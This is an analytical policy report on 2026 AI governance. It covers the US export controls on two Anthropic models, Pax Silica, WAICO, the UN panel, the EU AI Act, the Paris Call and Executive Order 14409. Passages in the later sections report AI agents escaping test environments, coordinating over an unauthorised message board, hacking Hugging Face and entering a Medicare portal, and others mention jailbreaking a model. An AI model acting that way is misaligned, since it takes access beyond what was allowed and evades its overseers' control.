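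The letter gave no details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, meaning get around its safeguards. That company was reportedly Amazon, according to CEPA. The official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but had failed to persuade it, and that the models should stay locked until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

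Anthropic replied that the technique, which it understood to concern Fable, essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law. It doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and said that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

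The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required" for either model, according to the letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Foreign access to Mythos took longer because Anthropic and the government were still working out which international partners could have it.

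Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them, according to DW. The quick settlement is consistent with both Anthropic's view that the threat was modest and the official's forecast that the government needed only a few weeks to protect itself, so it does not show who was right about the danger.

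### How allies took it

The European Union had particular reason to be annoyed. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and it lost that access days later. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Her remark is more telling because she used to work for Meta and is hardly a natural opponent of American technology companies.

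Helberg defended the government's approach on 25 June, saying it was managing the release of the most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The argument is serious, because if criminals could use a widely available model to break into hospitals, many of those hospitals would be in allied countries. But the order also shut out allied experts who could have used the models for defence, including staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release.

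At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, Lutnick suggested giving "trusted partners" privileged access to frontier models. That would have spared some allies, but CEPA points out that Washington could drop a country from the list whenever it liked.

The order also upset people who wanted the export programme to succeed. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers", according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. That was too strong, because the Commerce Department carried on with the programme. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the episode might be a one-off. Later in June, however, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

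Kerry compares the episode with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. Reports about American surveillance led European governments to look for alternatives to American data centres, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry thinks even a short embargo can cause lasting distrust. Such distrust changes what people buy only slowly, however, and American companies still dominate the European cloud market. Customers may leave faster this time, because replacing an AI model is often easier than moving a government's files.

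### What each kind of customer would have lost

Suppose three health ministries outside the United States had each built a system to help clinics sort test results. June would have gone very differently for each of them.

| What the ministry relied on | Lost from 12 June to 1 July | What Washington could do later |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, which Anthropic runs | The model, without notice | Suspend it again |
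| American chips in the ministry's own data centre | Nothing | Refuse to license new chips, or limit who may rent the old ones |
| An open-weight model on the ministry's own computers | Nothing | Very little about that copy |

The ministry that used Fable 5 could have switched to an older Anthropic model or to one from OpenAI or Google. The software change might take an afternoon, but doctors would want someone to test the new model before they used it with patients. A ministry that had prepared a backup might have lost a day, while one that hadn't could have lost most of the 19 days.

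Running Fable 5 from a data centre inside the country would not have helped, because the order applied to foreign users wherever the computers were. Kratsios offered local data centres and encryption as protection. These keep outsiders from reading a country's data, but they cannot keep a service running when the supplier's government forbids it.

Chips are safer, but a country also needs a model to run on them. A ministry with its own chips and a copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected in June. However, its model would have been less capable, it would have needed engineers to maintain it, and it would have had no guarantee that the developer would publish the next version. Kratsios's offer included American open-source models, so a country could accept it and still protect itself. The sensible arrangement for an essential service is to keep an open-weight model ready on local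 machines and use a hosted frontier model for work that could wait three weeks.

A new Commerce Department rule from November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they are not allowed to buy. An overseas data centre now needs a licence if it starts to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo, even if it bought its chips before the change. The rule closes a gap, because a company that can rent thousands of chips in another country has no need to smuggle them home. But it also makes owning chips a little less safe, because "it's yours" now comes with conditions on what the owner may do with them.

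The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence to equip its own data centre in Malaysia, while an American company building one there may not. Kratsios recommended local ownership, but Washington has made it harder than American ownership in these five countries.

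The department also used this rule to formally repeal the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which Kratsios had criticised for putting India in a second tier. The new country list is much narrower than the old worldwide licence requirement, and India is not on it. However, the commerce secretary can add countries, and being a partner is no protection. It did not protect Singapore, which was already a member of Pax Silica.

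### Pax Silica and "innovation sovereignty"

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of the chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Its second summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Ten new partners joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, which may explain part of the difference.

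A larger group of 35 countries signed a statement on AI at the summit. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) describes all of them as having joined the supply chain initiative, Pax Silica, but signing the statement did not make a country a member.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, is as weakly worded as the New Delhi Declaration. The signatories "support" regulation that favours innovation, "plan to deepen" cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, and "seek to foster" private investment. They will also look for chances to export AI together. The statement does not mention export controls, and no signatory promises to keep supplying another with models or chips, which was the promise many of them most needed that week.

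At the summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke of dispelling the "myth" of global AI governance in the UN and in a rival organisation that China is setting up. Yet the United States had just persuaded 34 other governments to endorse a common approach to regulating AI, set out in a text that suits Washington. Governments can join only by invitation.

Helberg renamed the American idea of sovereignty "innovation sovereignty" there. IANS quotes him as saying that the real measure of sovereignty was "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", rather than the ability to recreate today's technology. In February, Kratsios had wanted countries to own and control their AI. Helberg's measure is different, because a country could contribute to breakthroughs while controlling very little.

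Helberg's version works well for countries that make something irreplaceable. The Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing chips, so the United States has a strong reason to keep it as a partner. But members of Congress have proposed extending American export limits on such machines by law, and CEPA says this has angered the Dutch and Japanese governments. El Salvador, which also joined in June, has nothing comparable to withhold if Washington cuts off its access to a model.

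India raised the problem directly. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its technology ministry, said American officials had told the Indian delegation that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, reports that Krishnan also said the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. Together, these remarks suggest that Washington would decide whether to allow a model's release and would not cut off access afterwards.

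If the Americans keep to that, it would be a large improvement on what happened on 12 June. But the account comes from the Indian side, and Krishnan cautiously called it "an understanding", adding "I think that was an assurance". India had also just lost two models it already had. The promise does not cover models that Washington never approves for export. A written commitment would be more useful to India, particularly if it set a notice period and exempted essential services. A government could reasonably keep an exception for emergencies if it had to give its reasons.

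### What has arrived so far

The export programme has mostly involved choosing sellers. Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times what officials had expected. The dispute with Anthropic evidently did not deter American companies, but the applications are weaker evidence about foreign buyers, who were the ones with reason to worry.

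On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because an executive order has replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that applications for on-demand deals opened on 30 November. Neither the government nor the companies seem to have announced a foreign sale through the programme yet, which is not surprising after less than three weeks.

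The 33 packages come from consortia led by only 19 companies, among them Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). These companies were selling abroad long before the programme existed. Salesforce, another of those chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. This supports the warning by Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the government might simply approve deals industry would have pursued anyway. The programme will have achieved something if it brings AI to countries these companies had ignored or gets better terms for buyers, but we cannot tell from the list of sellers whether it will do either.

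Pax Silica has produced smaller but more concrete results. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for about three awards of $1 million to $50 million each. The money is for a system that checks where shipments of chips and minerals come from and speeds trusted ones through ports, starting with a trial in Panama. In August the department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI goods among allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The National Champions Initiative, the World Bank fund and the volunteer corps seem to have much less to show publicly. Officials warned in July that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff for this kind of work.

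The biggest recent transaction is a separate agreement with Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out permission to export up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, by the end of 2028. Qatar's national AI company may receive up to 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will operate. Qatar must accept security conditions on physical and remote access, and American officials will monitor compliance.

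## Where did other governments stand?

Most governments wanted more international cooperation on AI than the United States did, but very few asked for binding global rules. Washington was almost alone in opposing the UN Scientific Panel, but far more governments shared its preference for light regulation. Like the United States, China and India did not join two calls for tighter control of frontier models that other governments issued in the autumn of 2026.

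### India's bridge

Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior minister in India's foreign ministry, explained his government's position at the Global Dialogue in July. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that he wanted AI governance to preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, and national policy to spread AI's benefits to everyone without stifling innovation. He also said that developing countries must close large capacity gaps before they can take part meaningfully in AI governance.

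He has a point, because a regulator without engineers can't check what a company tells it about a model. But some rules need little technical skill to enforce, and India didn't wait for more capacity before setting deadlines in February for removing deepfakes. The gaps in its capacity are a better reason to spend money on filling them early than to delay rules.

Singh said that the New Delhi summit had reflected his principles, but this was an overstatement, since the New Delhi Declaration never mentions human rights. He also called the Dialogue a "deciding forum", although governments can only discuss AI there. He praised the UN as the world's foremost platform for consensus, which was nearly the opposite of Kratsios's view. Yet India had joined Pax Silica on the day Kratsios spoke, and had signed the American statement on AI opportunity less than two weeks before Singh's speech.

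India needs American chips and models, and its support for the UN helps it speak for developing countries. But a government in this position has good reason to avoid any text that Washington or Beijing dislikes. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that India did not sign the first of the autumn's two calls at its launch, but cautions that a missing signature does not prove opposition. India is not on the published lists for the second call either.

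### What developing countries asked for

The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so its common positions tend to be broad. Before the February vote on the Panel, according to the United Nations, Uruguay's delegate restated the bloc's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks that guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". The delegate did not say whether these frameworks should be binding, and the members might not agree on that. Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the bloc, but Paraguay voted with the United States and Tunisia abstained.

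In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Participants at the Bridgetown summit in November were more specific about capacity. Xinhua reports that they proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would provide the computing power together. For example, a university in Barbados and a health ministry in Saint Lucia could book time on the same machines instead of each paying for a data centre that stood idle at night. Members would have to agree on who goes first when demand is high.

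The participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Mia Mottley, the host, wanted all countries to be able to develop and try out AI in the way that suits them. Kratsios had also offered developing countries finance and expertise, so the two sides agree about much of what these countries lack but disagree about control. A country in a regional pool would share ownership with its neighbours and could run whichever models it liked, while the American programme sells packages that exclude Chinese technology.

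Some pooling of resources has already begun. Chatham House points to Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and to an African initiative that develops models in African languages and charges for services in local currencies. These projects are small compared with American companies' spending, but they don't depend on agreement between the great powers.

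### China's two channels

China supports the kind of global governance that Kratsios rejected, at least in general terms. In April 2026 its envoy to international organisations in Vienna called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, told a group of countries interested in AI capacity-building that global governance must keep pace with the technology (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). China also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and asked the UN Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

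China, meanwhile, has been building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, and lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela.

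The figure of 29 is out of date. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, bringing the total to at least 36 (Fudan University, 2026).

WAICO, an independent organisation in Shanghai, is hard to reconcile with the idea of the UN as the main channel. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in 2025 that it expected WAICO and the Global Dialogue to reinforce each other, and Guterres attended the signing, so the UN does not seem to regard WAICO as a threat. But an organisation's founders usually shape its rules before other countries can join. American officials worry about Chinese influence in UN bodies, but China will have much more influence in an organisation that it proposed and hosts than in the UN, where it is one of 193 members.

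It is less clear whether WAICO will do anything. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private meeting of AI policy specialists in late July at which speakers called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The speakers noted that few high-level figures had signed and that no Western country had joined. They also thought there were few African participants, which was a little unfair, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts 10 African and 12 Asian founders, and the signatures of 31 July bring the African total to 13.

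The criticism that WAICO is for show seems right so far, because China has not publicised a budget for it or a promise of computing power to its members. At the same meeting, speakers said that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models, which ministries can download, than through diplomacy. Still, some participants complained that Pax Silica also lacked a public plan, so this weakness is not unique to China.

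China has supported global governance most strongly where it involves principles and training. It did not sign either of the two calls other governments made in the autumn for independent testing of frontier models. Chinese officials may have objected to outside testing or disliked a European-led process. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Chinese and American representatives took opposite positions on global governance at the Security Council in September. But their governments also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

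### The European Union's binding law

The European Union is the main example of a large market with binding, general rules on AI. Its AI Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses, so a company that sells software for screening job applicants has more obligations than one that sells a spam filter. In Geneva, the European Commission's Roberto Viola said that the law intervenes only where the risk is "too high or unacceptable" (full text in European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). He argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. Kratsios had also named trust as a condition of adoption, but wanted much lighter rules to secure it.

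European governments have since moved some way towards the American view. In the summer of 2026 they agreed on the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the start of that ban in December.

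Washington can fairly argue from the delay that the EU's original timetable was too tight. The delay does not show that the rules were wrong, since the EU kept most of them. The AI Act is also a form of local governance, because it sets conditions for selling in the EU's own market. Kratsios recommended roughly this approach, although Vance had complained in Paris about excessive regulation.

The EU disagreed outright with Washington about the UN. In February, Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of all 27 EU members and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Viola said in July that the Panel must be free of external pressure, and that governments were basing major decisions on "projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure". He had a practical reason to want better evidence, because the EU has to decide which uses of AI its law should treat as high-risk.

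### The September call

Several middle powers (countries with diplomatic or economic weight but far less AI capacity than the United States or China) went further in the autumn. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call remained open to others, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Africa.

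The call's signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They did not name a case, but there had been several. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN Scientific Panel had just described how OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Anthony Albanese, who signed for Australia, disclosed the Medicare breach two days after the call appeared.

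The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability levels.

That institution is the closest any large group of governments has come to asking for what Kratsios warned against, but the word "explore" commits nobody to creating it. It is also odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, because a company can adopt a test as its own policy, but only a legislature or a regulator can require its competitors to use it.

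France, Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and China were absent from the launch. But France held the presidency of the Security Council that month and used it to convene the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. French diplomats argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise.

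### The Paris Call

President Macron then gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not Google or Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but did not sign, and neither did China.

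The first list of governments, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine, and dropped one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, without explanation. In the Dutch version and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories describe progress on "verification" as urgent, but the same sentence in the Canadian version omits that word.

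The signatories made three main promises:

- They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyberattacks or weapons and loss of human control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- They will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will disclose the known risks of their models and install ways to shut them down, even during training and internal use.
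- They will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

This goes well beyond the New Delhi Declaration, in which governments mostly took note of things. The promise about internal use is especially relevant because the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one. A shutdown switch would not have been enough, since OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks. The company would also have needed to monitor its agents in real time. The wording on this is weaker, because developers only "recognize the importance" of such monitoring.

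The language on incidents weakens in the same way. The signatories commit to sharing information in general, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing incident reporting and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. No one promised to warn a foreign government within a set number of days, the kind of promise Australia had lacked.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to set its own limit, and the Paris signatories cite those commitments approvingly but add no common limit. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", without settling who decides when it is appropriate.

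The best defence of the agreement is that governments can make it enforceable themselves. The companies that signed have already promised to comply strictly with any outside testing a country requires by law, though the promise has no effect in countries without such a requirement. This arrangement leaves authority with national governments, so it is much closer to what Kratsios said he wanted than to a world regulator. American objections to centralized control therefore do not explain why Washington stayed out, and the reports of the meeting do not give its reasons.

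Rules to protect children from AI attract wider agreement. A day after the Paris Call, the United Arab Emirates joined dozens of countries in a separate French declaration on the subject, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, had already adopted a declaration on children's online safety in June, in which they promised to make AI systems suit their users' ages.

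### How isolated was the United States?

Many governments that supported the UN Panel in February also joined the American statement on AI opportunity in June, and several took leading parts in both UN and American projects. Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads* describes a world dividing into blocs, with a strict European model, a flexible American one and a third emerging from the Global South. This division fits national laws reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to which governments work together.

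| Government | Work on UN governance or shared oversight | Work with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Helped steer the negotiations that created the Panel | Joined Pax Silica in June |
| El Salvador | Co-chaired the first Global Dialogue | Joined Pax Silica in June |
| Germany | Signed the September call | Joined Pax Silica in June |
| Netherlands | Signed the September call and the Paris Call | Joined Pax Silica in June |
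| Kazakhstan | Signed the September call | Joined Pax Silica in June |
| Singapore | Signed the September call | Already in Pax Silica |
| Britain | Signed the Paris Call | In Pax Silica |
| India | Backed the UN as the place to seek consensus | Joined Pax Silica in February and signed the June statement |

Kazakhstan also helped found WAICO in July, so within three months it had joined an American supply-chain partnership, a Chinese AI organisation and a mainly European appeal for an international institution. A country without frontier AI developers gives up little by joining all three, and it does not know which will supply its chips or set the rules it must follow.

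Given these overlaps, a signature on an American text is weak evidence of support for Kratsios's position. A government can favour business-friendly regulation and private investment, as the June statement does, and still want the UN to assess AI. Fear of losing access to American frontier models also mattered. At the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about these models after Washington's hold on Fable 5.

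The United States was more isolated on some issues than on others. In the vote on the Panel, only one other country sided with it, although many did not vote. On keeping regulation light and spreading AI quickly, it had India's agreement and some of Europe's. Its refusal to accept binding international limits on frontier models was not unusual. No large group of governments had promised to accept such limits, and even the September signatories wanted only to explore the idea of an institution.

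By November, though, the United States disagreed with several of its closest allies more than it had in New Delhi. Britain, like the United States, had refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, but both Britain and Japan signed the Paris Call without the United States. In February these governments had agreed with Washington on a text that did not mention safety, but after a series of incidents with AI agents, they wanted at least common tests and faster warnings.

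Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed the Paris Call. British diplomats will need wording that all three can accept, and India managed that in New Delhi only with a text that contained almost no commitments.

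## Which limits on AI does the Trump administration accept?

The Trump administration accepts limits on AI that it can set and lift by itself. Since February 2026 it has begun to examine some frontier models before their release, required a licence for foreigners to use two of them, and agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. It does not seem to have asked Congress to require developers to show that frontier models are safe, and it still refuses to give an international body any power over them.

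| Measure | Date | Whom it binds | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | May 2025 | Websites, and people who post intimate images | Congress |
| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | Federal agencies | The president |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Nobody | Any endorser, for itself |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Federal agencies | The president |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Anthropic | The Commerce Department, which did so after 18 days |
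| Accord with AI companies | September 2026 | Nobody | Any signatory, for itself |
| Incident channel with China | September 2026 | Nobody | Either government |

Only the Take It Down Act and the export controls put a legal duty on anyone outside the federal government. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The act is a national law against a specific harm, which is the kind of rule Kratsios recommended in New Delhi, and it resembles the deepfake rules India announced just before the summit.

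### One rulebook for the country

The administration wants Congress to turn the national framework that Kratsios described in New Delhi into a law that would also preempt, or override, state AI laws.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used his December 2025 order to pressure states. It directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration found too burdensome. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes the June 2026 order as building on this one. Another law firm, Pillsbury, reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would override some state laws.

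A single national rulebook would be simpler for companies, but none of the subjects Kratsios named for it covers the risks of frontier models, which some state laws address. A 2025 California law requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents to the state. It made one of the Seoul promises a legal duty. If Congress overrode that law without replacing it, the United States would have fewer limits on frontier AI.

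### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its main subject is AI that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the full text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The part on frontier models works in five steps:

1. Officials from the Treasury and the security agencies develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
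2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model crosses the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
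5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Before designating a model, the NSA director must consult several officials, including the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Kratsios holds that post, so he has a formal role in deciding which American models need special handling.

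The government can get a model up to 30 days before the trusted partners do, though news reports often describe a 30-day review before public release. If a company plans to give a model to banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But a developer could share the model for only a few hours, or not at all, without breaking any rule.

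The order also includes a disclaimer: its section on frontier models gives officials no power to make developers obtain a licence or any other approval before they build or release a new model. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two acts are legally compatible because the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section of the order.

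Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final version cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, 2026, *Trump signs AI order after delay*). Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR Group, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a minor win for the industry but said companies still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory (BGR Group, 2026).

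The order has two large gaps as a limit on AI. It covers cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or models that escape their developer's control. And because the government gets access to a model before its release, developers have no occasion to offer it models that they only use internally, like the one behind the Medicare breach.

A later section of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such break-ins were already a crime, which generally requires intent, so it fits a criminal who sends an agent into a bank's computers better than a company whose agent enters a health portal without being told to.

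### Voluntary testing in private

In August 2024, before Trump returned to office, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models for testing before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it as the industry's point of contact for voluntary tests. CAISI can tell a company what it finds, but these agreements give it no power to stop a release.

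The June order gave the decisive role to the NSA instead. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only one of the bodies consulted. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* sums up the change in its title. The NSA probably knows more about breaking into computers than any standards body, but a classified result is of little use to a hospital in another country or to a researcher who wants to check it.

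Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and on 4 August they met the companies at the White House to go through it. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only participating companies would see the details. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" should not regulate such an important technology.

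Secrecy makes sense for the tests, because publishing them would help developers train models to pass and might suggest methods to attackers. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rest of the review process, because the government could say how long reviews last and what happens after a bad result without revealing how to attack a power station.

The reviews also may not be entirely voluntary. According to an administration official, the June export controls followed Anthropic's refusal to pause its release. Forlini reports that the government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month. Neither company was legally required to cooperate, but both knew from Anthropic's case that refusing could lead to export controls.

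### The accord with the companies

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company's main promises are to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to work to ensure that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

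The promise about hacking directly addresses the summer's incidents. The audit could be more useful in the long run, because an outsider may notice what a company's own staff have missed for weeks. But a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against public standards, and investors can read the result. Under this accord, each company seems free to design its own controls, so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The auditor also reports to the board.

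Google and Meta signed this accord but not the Paris Call six weeks later. The Paris Call places more demands on developers, and foreign governments helped write it. Either difference might explain why the two companies did not sign it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which for international agreements means non-binding. The text does add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was a mistake to rely so heavily on self-policing, because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Amodei signed, but said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

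### Agreements with China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, described a protocol to keep terrorists from getting the most advanced models.

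Bessent's idea would suit both governments well. Neither gains if a terrorist group obtains a model that can plan a cyberattack, so they can cooperate on this without much trust. Open-weight models, which Chinese companies publish in large numbers, make this harder. A serious protocol would have to define when a model is too dangerous to publish, so the two governments would be setting a rule for developers in both countries.

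When Xi visited Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a US–China dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, as Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official wordings, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout.

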